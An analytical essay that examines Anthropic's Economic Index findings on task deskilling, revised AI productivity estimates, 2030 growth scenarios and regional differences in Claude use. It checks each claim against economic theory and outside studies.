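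## Whether Claude takes the harder or the simpler part of a job

Two jobs with the same coverage can change in opposite ways. If Claude takes over the simplest tasks, the worker spends more of the day on difficult ones, but if it takes over the most difficult tasks, routine work is left. To see which is more common, Anthropic removed every task that appears in the Claude.ai data from each occupation's list and compared the average schooling needed for the remaining tasks with the original average. The average fell in most occupations, which Anthropic calls deskilling.

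### How Anthropic scored each task

O*NET doesn't list how much schooling a single task requires. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has education figures for whole occupations, so Anthropic used those to train a model that predicts schooling from a task's wording. Software turns each task statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a linear regression relates those numbers to occupations' education levels. Tasks with similar meanings get similar scores, even if they belong to very different jobs.

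Legal secretaries, for example, are in an occupation rated at 12 years of education. But the model estimates 17.7 years for one of their tasks, searching legal publications and databases for laws and rulings relevant to a current case. The estimate is higher because the task resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

That score may be too high. A secretary who looks up a ruling a lawyer has already named isn't doing a lawyer's research, but a task statement could describe both in much the same words. Without official figures for single tasks, it's hard to tell how often the model makes this kind of mistake.

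Weighted by employment, all O*NET tasks require an average of 13.2 years of schooling, and the tasks in the Claude.ai data require an average of 14.4, about the level of a two-year college degree. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that predicted AI exposure rises with the preparation an occupation requires, then levels off or falls for occupations that take four years or more to enter.

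The evidence for deskilling comes from comparing tasks within each occupation, because the 1.2-year gap could arise even if no job lost its harder tasks. An economy might have equal numbers of lawyers, whose tasks all need 18 years of education, and cleaners, whose tasks all need 11. If Claude covered half of the lawyers' tasks and none of the cleaners', the covered tasks would average 18 years and all tasks 14.5, but neither job would become simpler.

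### Travel agents, technical writers and property managers

Anthropic gives examples of tasks that Claude covers and tasks that would remain, with the predicted years of schooling for most of them:

| Occupation | Tasks in the Claude.ai data | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tour packages (13.5), working out travel costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0), collecting payment (11.5) |
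| Technical writers | Following a field to see what needs revising (18.7), reviewing published material and recommending changes (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6), observing production and experiments (13.5) |
| Property managers | Keeping sales records (12.8), comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architecture firms, meeting with boards |

The four travel agent tasks average 12.6 years. Without the two that Claude covers, the average falls to 11.75. For technical writers, the same calculation gives a fall from 15.55 to 13.55 years. Both calculations use only the quoted tasks and count each one equally, so the change for each whole occupation could be quite different.

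Several teaching professions also count as deskilled. Claude covers grading, advising students, writing grants and doing research, which leaves teachers with lecturing in person and managing a classroom. This probably doesn't make teaching easier. Keeping thirty teenagers' attention is difficult, but a description of that task may resemble the work of classroom assistants, who usually have less schooling than teachers.

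Property managers would instead be upskilled, because Claude covers their paperwork and leaves them the negotiations. Yet the tasks they would lose score less than a year of education below those travel agents would lose. Working out prices counts as harder work in one of these jobs and easier work in the other. An error of a year in a few scores could therefore change an occupation's classification from deskilled to upskilled.

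### What the theory of expertise predicts

Anthropic modeled the exercise on *Expertise* (2025), a paper by the MIT economists Autor and Thompson. In their theory, people can do every task up to their level of expertise and none above it. Each occupation combines easy and hard tasks, and its workers must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest of these remaining tasks therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

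If automation removes the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and wages fall relative to the rest of the economy. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining work is more specialized and fewer people can do it, so wages rise and employment falls. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), wages may also stay flat in the first case, and employment may also stay flat in the second.

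Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost some of their most expert tasks and kept counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

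The same pattern held across 303 US occupations, which is more convincing than two examples. However, Autor and Thompson acknowledge that computers may instead have made accounting clerks so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

Applied to Claude's use, the theory would predict lower wages and more jobs for technical writers and travel agents, and higher wages and fewer jobs for property managers. Anthropic says this holds only if schooling is a good proxy for expertise. The prediction also doesn't account for changes in the number of tasks. Autor and Thompson found that occupations tend to shrink when they lose tasks and grow when they gain them, separately from any change in expertise. For travel agents, the drop in expertise would raise employment while the loss of tasks would reduce it, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. For property managers, both effects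 would reduce employment.

Wages could also depend on how much the remaining work overlaps with other jobs. A travel agent who mainly issues tickets and takes payments does much the same work as a cashier. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) extends Autor and Thompson's theory by arguing that this overlap makes workers easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining power.

Historical evidence also counts against the prediction. Anthropic cites Webb (2020), which found that employment and wages in an occupation both tend to fall after patents appear for technologies that automate its tasks. Under the expertise theory, they should usually move in opposite directions.

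### Why schooling is a poor measure of expertise

Autor and Thompson measure expertise by the words used to describe a task, not by the worker's education. They look for words that are rare in everyday English but point clearly to one field. By this measure, a task described with many plumbing or engineering terms is expert work, whatever the worker's schooling.

Anthropic gives the example of an electrician's task: "Connect wires to circuit breakers, transformers, or other components." Its own model rates this as low-education work, while Autor and Thompson's approach would rate it as highly expert. Electricians learn much of their trade on the job, which years of schooling don't measure. If a machine took over the wiring, Anthropic's exercise could show electricians being upskilled, while Autor and Thompson's could show them losing their most valuable skill. The two approaches would then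 give opposite predictions for electricians' wages.

An average can also hide a barrier to entry. Suppose a job has five tasks that need 18, 16, 16, 12 and 12 years of schooling. Removing the two 16-year tasks lowers the average from 14.8 to 14, but nobody new can enter the job, because it still includes the 18-year task. Autor and Thompson's theory focuses on the hardest task, although they too use averages when they test it on real occupations. In the quoted examples, however, the hardest task is among those removed, so the highest score falls from 13.5 to 12.0 for travel agents and from 18.7 to 13.6 for technical writers.

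### Whether AI affects one task or most of the job

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) also consider whether AI affects most of a job's tasks or only a few. A customer service chatbot may handle nearly everything a support worker does, while software that files expense reports takes over one chore and frees time for other work.

They describe each job by the average exposure of its tasks to AI, m, and by the concentration of that exposure, C, which is the average squared difference between each task's exposure and m. In a job with five equally important tasks, an exposure of 0.2 on every task gives m = 0.2 and C = 0. An exposure of 1 on one task and 0 on the others also gives m = 0.2, but C = 0.16. In the second case, the worker can spend more time on the four tasks with no exposure.

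To test this, Hampole and colleagues used online resumes to identify the AI systems US public companies had built, then matched those systems to O*NET tasks. When an occupation's average exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the company's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When concentration was one standard deviation higher, the share rose by about 7.5%. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss.

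Concentration helps only if workers can usefully spend the freed time on their remaining tasks. A property manager with less paperwork can negotiate more contracts, but a travel agent can print only as many tickets as customers have booked. Hampole and colleagues' data end in 2023 and mostly cover systems from before generative AI, so the percentages may not apply to Claude.

### Covered tasks are not removed tasks

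The most basic objection to the exercise is that a task can appear in the data even if workers still do it. A family planning its holiday with Claude could add a travel agent's task to the data. The agent might lose a customer as a result, but that doesn't reduce the agent's remaining work to printing tickets.

Anthropic's summary of the report calls the removal of tasks an "experiment" and says the company is "not necessarily predicting" that deskilling will occur. The labor market could adjust in ways that the calculation ignores. Some coverage left out this caution. heise online's *AI Use* reported that the complex parts of many jobs disappear and the routine work remains, as if Anthropic had observed this in workplaces.

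Jobs also gain tasks. If travel agents began checking itineraries written by AI, and that task needed 14 years of schooling, their three remaining tasks would average 12.5 years, almost back to the original 12.6. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, new kinds of work have historically created demand for scarce expertise and paid a premium. Autor and Thompson also found that wages rose in occupations that gained expert tasks.

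O*NET records such changes slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) compared the 2018 and 2022 editions of O*NET and found that about 54% of the occupations it could match had identical task lists in both. O*NET surveys each occupation only about every five years, so some of those jobs probably changed without their lists being updated.

A single list also hides differences between people with the same job title. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that core bookkeeping made up 68% of the tasks mentioned in Chinese job advertisements for the lowest-paid accountants and 49% for the highest-paid. Software that did the bookkeeping would therefore take away much more of the lowest-paid accountants' work. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) also project that wage effects will differ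 widely within occupations, because automation makes the remaining tasks more important and workers aren't equally good at them. If AI took over revising text, for example, a technical writer who is good at interviewing engineers might gain, while one who is good at revising might lose.

Anthropic itself raises the further objection that experts who can understand and check Claude's work may become more valuable, because Claude succeeds somewhat less often on complex tasks. In Autor and Thompson's terms, if only an expert can spot the errors in a draft, the job still requires an expert even when Claude writes every draft. But one expert might check the work that several used to write, so there could be fewer positions even if the experts who remain are paid more.

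AI can also make a task easier without removing it, a possibility that Althoff and Reichardt (2026) include in their model of the labor market. Less expert workers could then take on the task. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think AI could open parts of medicine, law and software development to more people in this way, while reducing the value of other workers' expertise.

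### What job advertisements show so far

For jobs to change as the exercise suggests, the tasks that AI can do must first become a smaller part of them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) found signs of this in a sample of 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. A language model listed the tasks in each posting and judged whether generative AI could substantially speed them up. From the third quarter of 2023, such tasks made up less of the advertised work than in 2021. Shifts in hiring between types of job accounted for 52% of the change. Another 39.5% came from changes in the tasks within jobs of the same occupation, industry and level of seniority, and the rest came from the two happening together.

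Chen and colleagues also found that tasks exposed to AI became less common in 752.6 million Chinese job advertisements from 2022 to mid-2026, but almost entirely because employers advertised fewer of the occupations that contain them. The mix of tasks within the remaining occupations stayed flat. The two studies' results differ, but they cover different economies and measure tasks differently, so both could be right. Neither establishes that AI caused the changes, and advertisements describe the work employers want done, which may not match what employees do.

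Both studies also sort tasks by whether AI could do them, not by whether they are the harder or easier part of the job. The consulting firm PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) does make that distinction. It puts 52% of jobs in a group that AI is shifting toward less expert tasks and 22% in a group shifting toward more expert ones, which agrees with the direction of Anthropic's result. However, PwC's figures appear to rest on estimates of which tasks AI can automate, so they depend on the same assumption that those tasks leave the job.

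Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested the wage prediction most directly, using hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT's release. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that wages rose where AI could do the less skilled part of a job and fell where it could do the specialized part, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the increase as slight two and a half years after the release. Postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI. That average covers both jobs whose expert tasks are exposed and jobs whose simple tasks are exposed, so it can't show whether employment grows when AI takes over the expert part.

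## Why the productivity estimate was cut from 1.8 to about 1 percentage point

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of US labor productivity, the value of what the economy produces per hour of work. The estimate came from the study in which Tamkin and McCrory first had Claude judge how long tasks take. In January 2026, Anthropic got 1.8 again from a larger sample, then lowered it to 1.2 or 1.0 by allowing for failed tasks. Also allowing for tasks that AI doesn't speed up brought it as low as 0.6. The estimate fell because Anthropic changed how it added up the time savings, not because Claude had become worse.

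These figures apply to a hypothetical scenario and are not forecasts. In that scenario, the whole US economy adopts the AI of late 2025 over ten years, uses it for the tasks people already brought to Claude, and never gets a better model.

### From minutes saved to economic growth

The November calculation uses Claude's estimates of how long each O*NET task takes without AI and with it. A task's score is the natural logarithm of the first estimate divided by the second. A task that falls from an hour to 12 minutes scores ln 5, or about 1.61. Tasks that don't appear in the data score zero.

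Anthropic multiplies each score by the share of an occupation's working time that goes to the task, which Claude also estimated. For programmers, Claude put writing and maintaining code at 23% of their time and analyzing and rewriting programs at 15%. Anthropic then multiplies by the occupation's share of all US wages, adds up the results and spreads the total over ten years:

annual gain = 1/10 × sum of (share of wages × share of time × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

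An occupation that accounts for 1% of US wages, and whose workers spend a fifth of their time on a task that AI speeds up fivefold, would add 0.01 × 0.2 × 1.61 (the natural log of 5), or about 0.3%, to productivity over the decade. The estimated gains across all occupations came to about 18% in total, or 1.8 percentage points a year. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain, general and operations managers for about 6%, and market research and marketing specialists for 5%. Restaurants, construction and retail contributed little because few of their tasks appeared in the data.

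The weights come from Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. If one part of the economy becomes slightly more efficient, total output rises by that improvement multiplied by the part's share of spending. When an activity that makes up 1% of spending becomes 10% cheaper, total output rises by about 0.1%, regardless of how that activity combines with others.

That rule is accurate only for small changes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Anthropic's economists, warns of this problem for large AI gains. With a fivefold speedup, adding up logarithms amounts to assuming that customers keep spending the same share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper, so if legal memos cost a fifth as much, customers would buy about five times as many. That could be true of software, but it's hard to imagine for tax returns.

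By a rough calculation, about half of the 1.8 points depends on people doing much more of the work that AI speeds up. If AI speeds up the average covered task fivefold, a total gain of 18% means that covered tasks account for about 11% of US wages (0.18 divided by 1.61, the natural log of 5). A fivefold speedup removes 80% of the time from that 11% of the work, so people doing the same work as before would save about 9% of their working time, or about half of the 18%.

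### Where "halved" is right

Anthropic's January results, in percentage points of growth a year, were:

| What the calculation allows for | Claude.ai data | API data |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Easy switching between tasks (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Anthropic gives only ranges for two of the rows, 0.7 to 0.9 for the third and 2.2 to 2.6 for the fifth. It also says the API result responds more strongly to the elasticity, which indicates which end of each range belongs to which sample.

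The two samples give the same starting figure. API use covers fewer tasks, which lowers the estimate, but its speedups are larger, which raises it by about as much.

Anthropic writes in the introduction to its productivity chapter that allowing for reliability "roughly halves the implied gains", to about 1.0 percentage point. This describes the API estimate, which falls by 44%; the Claude.ai estimate falls by a third. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, uses the larger cut, although the article gives the range as 1.0 to 1.2. Allowing for bottlenecks but not failures cuts the Claude.ai estimate by exactly half. With both adjustments, the Claude.ai estimate falls by more than half and the API estimate by two-thirds.

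### A home inspector's day

The bottleneck rows depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the slow ones hold back the whole job. Above 1, workers can concentrate on the tasks AI has sped up. At exactly 1, the calculation is the same as the original.

Anthropic's November study used the example of a home inspector, who may write reports faster with AI but still has to travel to each house and look at it. Suppose she spends half her time inspecting and half writing, and AI makes the writing five times as fast. Her output then rises by these multiples:

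| Elasticity | Anthropic's formula | If she can shift her time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

With two equal tasks and an elasticity σ other than 1, Anthropic's formula is:

output = (½ × 5^ρ + ½ × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the output is 1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1.67.

In this formula, the inspector still spends half her day writing reports, even though she can now write them five times as fast. A real inspector would probably visit more houses. If she can choose the best mix at an elasticity of 0.5, she spends 69% of her time inspecting, and her output rises to 1.91 times its original level instead of 1.67.

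She could reach 1.67 if every house needed exactly one inspection and one report. Before AI, she spent an hour on each task and finished four houses in an eight-hour day. Now each house takes an hour and 12 minutes, so she finishes 6.7. For people who can rearrange their day, Anthropic's 0.5 case is therefore as strict as assuming that one task can't replace another at all. This is also why bottlenecks cut the Claude.ai estimate in half, to 0.9 points a year. That is close to the 9% of working time that AI would save over a decade if everybody did the same work as today.

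Economists don't agree on the right elasticity. Like the January report, Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, but they cite other estimates above and below 1. They also let workers move between tasks, so their 0.5 is less restrictive than the January report's.

Anthropic cites an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because the tasks that AI can't do become bottlenecks and therefore more valuable. If AI made the inspector's reports quick to write, for example, her time inspecting homes would become the scarce part of the service. This benefit lasts only until AI can do the whole job.

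Similarly, AI could help scientists come up with hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. Testing would then become the bottleneck, and a large time saving on hypotheses would produce a smaller gain in finished research.

### What a failed attempt costs

Critics of the November estimate said it ignored the time workers spend checking AI's output. Anthropic responded by multiplying the logarithm of each task's speedup by the task's success rate. If Claude succeeds with 60% of the inspector's reports, she writes 2.63 times as fast instead of 5 times as fast, and at an elasticity of 1 her output is multiplied by 1.62 instead of 2.24.

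A failure in this calculation saves nothing, but it doesn't cost anything either. That's generous, as ten reports show:

- Without AI, they take 600 minutes.
- With Anthropic's discount, they take about 228 minutes.
- If six succeed at 12 minutes each and she writes the other four by hand, they take 312 minutes.
- If she also loses 12 minutes on each failed attempt, they take 360 minutes.

Most of the difference comes from averaging logarithms instead of minutes, and the rest comes from the lost time. Anthropic defends its method by assuming that a task consists of smaller parts and that workers use AI only for the parts where it works. The inspector might write about the roof herself and let Claude describe the plumbing. The assumption is reasonable for experienced users, but they have to know in advance where Claude will fail.

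At Claude.ai's average success rate of 67%, and assuming a fivefold speedup for every task, counting minutes would reduce the estimate from 1.8 percentage points to about 0.9. Subtracting the time lost on failed attempts too would reduce it to about 0.7. These figures are rough, but they suggest that 1.2 is too high if people often discover a failure only after trying.

The discount also doesn't account for the time spent checking Claude's work, which was the original complaint. The inspector has to read every report carefully because she doesn't know in advance which ones are good. If reading takes six minutes, a successful report takes 18 minutes in total, and the speedup is 3.3 even if Claude never fails.

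The cut could also be too large. A failed chat may leave a usable draft, and Claude's estimate of time with AI may already include the minutes people spent on failed attempts. The API figure of 1.0 could be too low for another reason, which is that some of the failures behind it may be parts of jobs that later succeeded.

### The cut-off of 200 conversations

The choice of which tasks to count affects the estimate more than any of these adjustments. According to a footnote in the January report, Anthropic got 1.8 percentage points from a million conversations by counting only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cut-off it chose to reproduce the earlier result. When it counted every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimate rose to roughly 5 percentage points a year.

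The November study also used a minimum of 15 conversations per task, but its sample was only 100,000 conversations. The minimum was therefore 0.015% of the sample, equivalent to 150 conversations in a million. In a larger sample, more rare tasks reach 15 conversations, and each adds to the total. If the minimum stayed at 15, the estimate would keep growing as Anthropic collected more data, even if people's use of Claude didn't change.

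Anthropic calls the jump to 5 points mechanical and is right not to treat it as a discovery, but the cutoff of 200 conversations has no independent justification either. A task with 199 conversations adds nothing to the estimate, while at 200 its full speedup is applied to every American who does that task. At a fivefold speedup, an estimate of 5 points would mean that covered tasks account for about 31% of US wages instead of 11%.

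The January report's Claude.ai data doesn't confirm the 1.8-point estimate, because Anthropic set the cut-off to produce that figure. The API data is slightly stronger evidence, since the same cut-off also gave 1.8 there. The percentage reduction for failed tasks is also more reliable than the estimate itself. If rare tasks succeed about as often as common ones, accounting for failures would reduce an estimate of 5 points to about 3.3, which is again a cut of a third.

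### Acemoglu's estimate and trials at work

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same theorem but estimated a far smaller gain, with AI raising total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output for given amounts of labor and capital. It rises less than labor productivity in these models because companies that adopt AI also invest more in equipment.

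Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8 percentage points corresponds to total factor productivity growth of about 1.1 points a year, or some 11% over the decade, which is about 16 times Acemoglu's estimate. Even the most cautious January figure, 0.6 points, corresponds to nearly 4% over the decade, five times Acemoglu's estimate.

Both estimates use the same method, so the gap comes from their inputs. Acemoglu assumed that companies would profitably use AI for just under 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years and save about 27% of the labor cost of each, a figure he took from two early studies of AI at work. Anthropic's calculation implies about 11% of tasks and savings of 80%. In logarithms, the gain per task is about 0.31 for Acemoglu and 1.61 for Anthropic, so most of the gap comes from different estimates of how much time AI saves when people use it.

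Anthropic's economists have since moved much closer to Acemoglu on this point. Korinek and colleagues, including Peter McCrory, a lead author of both earlier Anthropic estimates, used field trials and data from leading companies to estimate the current gain per task at 0.30 to 0.45. This means saving 26% to 36% of the time on a task. They note that the gain is about a quarter of the one estimated from Claude conversations, which implied a time saving of 80%.

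Using those gains and leaving the rest of the November calculation unchanged lowers the estimate from 1.8 to about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. This figure needs no further discount for failures, because a trial that measures finished work already includes the time lost to mistakes and checking. The January report's success discount therefore closes less than half of the gap between Claude's estimates and the trial results, in proportional terms.

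One reason for the rest is that people choose when to use Claude. If the inspector asks for help with only one report in five, the one best suited to Claude, the data will show a fivefold speedup. Anthropic's calculation applies that speedup to all five reports, but her average time per report actually falls from 60 minutes to about 50, a saving of 16%.

Trials have weaknesses too. They mostly test older models and rarely let a company reorganize itself around the new tool. Anthropic notes that the largest gains from earlier technologies, such as electricity, came from reorganizing production. But trials of single tasks can also overstate the gain from a whole project, and Anthropic cites a randomized trial of complete software features that found no time savings. Trials are still better evidence of how AI affects an average hour of work than Claude's reading of its own conversations.

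### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues replaced the single estimate with three scenarios. They didn't attach probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
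| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Hulten's theorem still gives a good approximation for the first two scenarios. In the substantial scenario, the gain in total factor productivity is 0.60 (labor's share of income) × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%. The exact solution in their model is 2.9%, and research that AI speeds up adds a little more.

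People in this scenario do 12% of the economy's work with AI, close to the 11% implied by the November estimate. The November estimate's productivity gain is more than three times as large because it assumes a fivefold speedup, while Korinek and colleagues assume a speedup of about 1.6 times. Even their extreme scenario uses only half of Claude's estimated gain per task.

Most of the very high growth in the extreme scenario comes from automation. AI does 90% of the affected work without a human, so the economy can expand by adding computers and other capital instead of workers. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI, and GDP rises much more than total factor productivity. None of the January figures includes growth from automation, because Anthropic treated AI as making existing workers faster.

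Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected from AI. The median respondent expected it to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third by 2030, which is close to what the trials suggest and far below Claude's 80%. About 30% expected no time saving. Together, the median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because laboratory work and other physical tasks remain a bottleneck. If those reviewers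 are right, every estimate here could be too low, since the November and January calculations leave out research.

### What US productivity figures can show so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, put US productivity growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947.

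The rise from 1.5% to 2.3% happens to equal the 0.8 points that Anthropic calculated for Claude.ai with both adjustments, but comparing the two cycles can't isolate the effect of AI. The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT appeared and includes the pandemic, and the previous one began with the financial crisis.

Growth in a single quarter is even weaker evidence. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6%, and that growth in the quarter before was 2.1%. The full-year figure was also revised, from 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

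Any effect of AI so far is probably smaller than these revisions. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks and that people use it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. With their gains per task of 0.30 to 0.45, this would have raised output per hour by about half a percent since 2024, or roughly a quarter of a point a year. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its growth rate for the entire cycle by nearly as much, from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

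The baseline has also risen. In November 2025, Anthropic said a gain of 1.8 percentage points would double US productivity growth, which had averaged 1.8% since 2019. Against the current average of 2.3%, the same gain would increase growth by about three-quarters. The baseline rose by half a point, almost as much as Anthropic lowered its estimate, from 1.8 to 1.2, when it allowed for failures.

Official figures also can't directly test an estimate that assumes full adoption and unchanged models, because neither condition holds. They could help distinguish the 2030 scenarios, but these differ by only a few tenths of a percent of GDP before mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other economic shocks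 could hide the early signs.

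## Where Claude is used: countries, US states and the warning about inequality

The productivity estimates assume that the whole US economy adopts AI, but in late 2025 people in some places used Claude many times as much as people in others. Anthropic located each Claude.ai conversation by its internet address and compared places with the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI), which Appel and colleagues had introduced in September 2025:

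AUI = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

In the January report, Anthropic gives Denmark an index of 2.1, so Danes aged 15 to 64 used Claude about twice as much as average. A country with 0.1% of the population and the same index would account for 0.21% of conversations.

The ranking by total use is quite different because it also depends on population. The US, India, Japan, the UK and South Korea had the most Claude.ai use in November 2025. India comes second only because it has so many people. In August it had 7.2% of conversations but an index of 0.27, about a quarter of the average. Israel led the index that month at 7 but has too few people to rank near the top in total use.

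An index of 1 is the average for the countries in Anthropic's data, not for the world. Dividing India's 7.2% share of usage by its index of 0.27 gives about 27%, which should be its share of the working-age population. India's real share of the world's working-age population is under a fifth, so the index must leave out some large countries. China is one of them, as Strauss notes in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (2026).

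Like the rest of the Claude.ai data, the index counts conversations rather than people and leaves out the plans that organizations buy for their staff. Anthropic also excluded conversations through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and dropped the Seychelles and Wyoming because much of their traffic that week was abusive.

### Income and use

Across countries, 1% higher GDP per person goes with about 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person (2 to the power of 0.7), and a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. Because use rises less than proportionally with income, Claude use would be spread more evenly than income if income were the only difference between countries.

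Income doesn't fully explain the differences in use between countries. Strauss calculates that Israel used Claude about three times as much as its income predicts, while the Gulf states used it less than predicted. Anthropic also cautions that income may be a proxy for other conditions and may not itself drive adoption.

Strauss argues that a single figure of 0.7 hides too much variation between countries. Splitting Anthropic's data into three income groups of 38 countries gives 0.76 for the poorest, 0.44 for the middle and 0.63 for the richest. In the middle group, a country twice as rich would use Claude only about 1.4 times as much. Strauss concludes that countries such as Brazil and Malaysia are adopting AI more than their wealth predicts, and could speed up adoption through education and infrastructure without waiting to get richer.

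The split is worth making, but the conclusion goes too far. A flatter line means that use differs less between the poorer and richer members of the group, not that the group as a whole uses Claude more than expected. A follow-up post, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), adds that GDP per person explains only about 17% of the variation among middle-income countries. But the richest country in that group, Poland, has only about four times the income of the poorest, South Africa. Over such a narrow range, other differences would matter a lot even if 0.7 were right everywhere. Strauss's range for the overall figure, 0.33 to 0.74, also includes 0.7.

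So income predicts that Denmark will use Claude far more than Nigeria, but it doesn't reliably predict whether Brazil will use it more than Malaysia.

### Coursework in poorer countries, personal use in richer ones

Coursework makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, and Indonesia has the largest share. Work and personal use are more common in richer countries, though the highest work shares are in Brazil and the Balkans. Anthropic notes that Microsoft found a similar pattern, with more AI use for school where incomes are lower and more for leisure where they are higher.

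Anthropic offers several explanations. Countries with few users may still be at the coding and studying stage of the adoption curve. Coding made up over half of India's use in August 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. Price may also matter, because people who can't afford a subscription may find the free version good enough for homework but not for a large software project. People in richer countries may also have more free time and a steadier internet connection, which make it easier to chat about a holiday or a recipe.

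Age could matter too. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, so more of their users may simply be students.

If price is the main cause, the pattern should mostly disappear among people on the free plan. If the main cause is the adoption curve, personal use should grow in poorer countries as more people there sign up. Anthropic could check the first prediction from its own records, but the January report combines the free and paid plans in its country figures.

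### Why some US states use Claude more

The five US states with the most use accounted for 50% of the country's Claude.ai conversations in November but 38% of its working-age population. Washington, D.C., which Anthropic counts as a state, led in use per person in August with an index of 3.82, just ahead of Utah at 3.78. D.C.'s use per person was still about four times the expected level in February 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

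A state's mix of jobs seems to matter more than its income. A 1% larger share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs goes with about 0.36% more use per person, so doubling that share, from 3% to 6% for example, goes with about 28% more use. This share accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use among states. Use was also higher in states whose overall mix of jobs was more like the mix of tasks people bring to Claude.

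### How quickly the states are evening out

Anthropic measures the inequality between states with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state has the same use per person and approaches 1 when a single state accounts for all use. The coefficient fell from 0.37 in August to 0.32 in November. If it kept falling by 0.05 every three months, it would reach zero in a little under two years.

A steady fall of 0.05 is an optimistic assumption, because gaps usually close more slowly as they get smaller. If the coefficient instead fell by about 14% each quarter, it would take four years to lose 90% of its value.

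Anthropic's main estimate uses a model of this second kind:

ln(AUI now) = β × ln(AUI three months ago)

Here β is the share of a state's gap that remains after a quarter. The model measures the gap in logarithms, with an index of 1 as the point where it closes. With a β of 0.77, a state that starts at 2 falls to 1.7 after three months and to about 1.3 after a year. The time needed to close 90% of a gap is ln(0.1)/ln(β) quarters, which gives the following results for Anthropic's estimates:

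| Estimate | β | Years to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| Simple regression, larger states count more | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Corrected for noise | 0.89 | 4.9 |
| Corrected for noise, larger states count more | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic's benchmark for 20th-century technologies | 0.99 | 57 |

The range of two to five years comes from the estimates in the first four rows. Even the slowest is more than ten times as fast as the benchmark.

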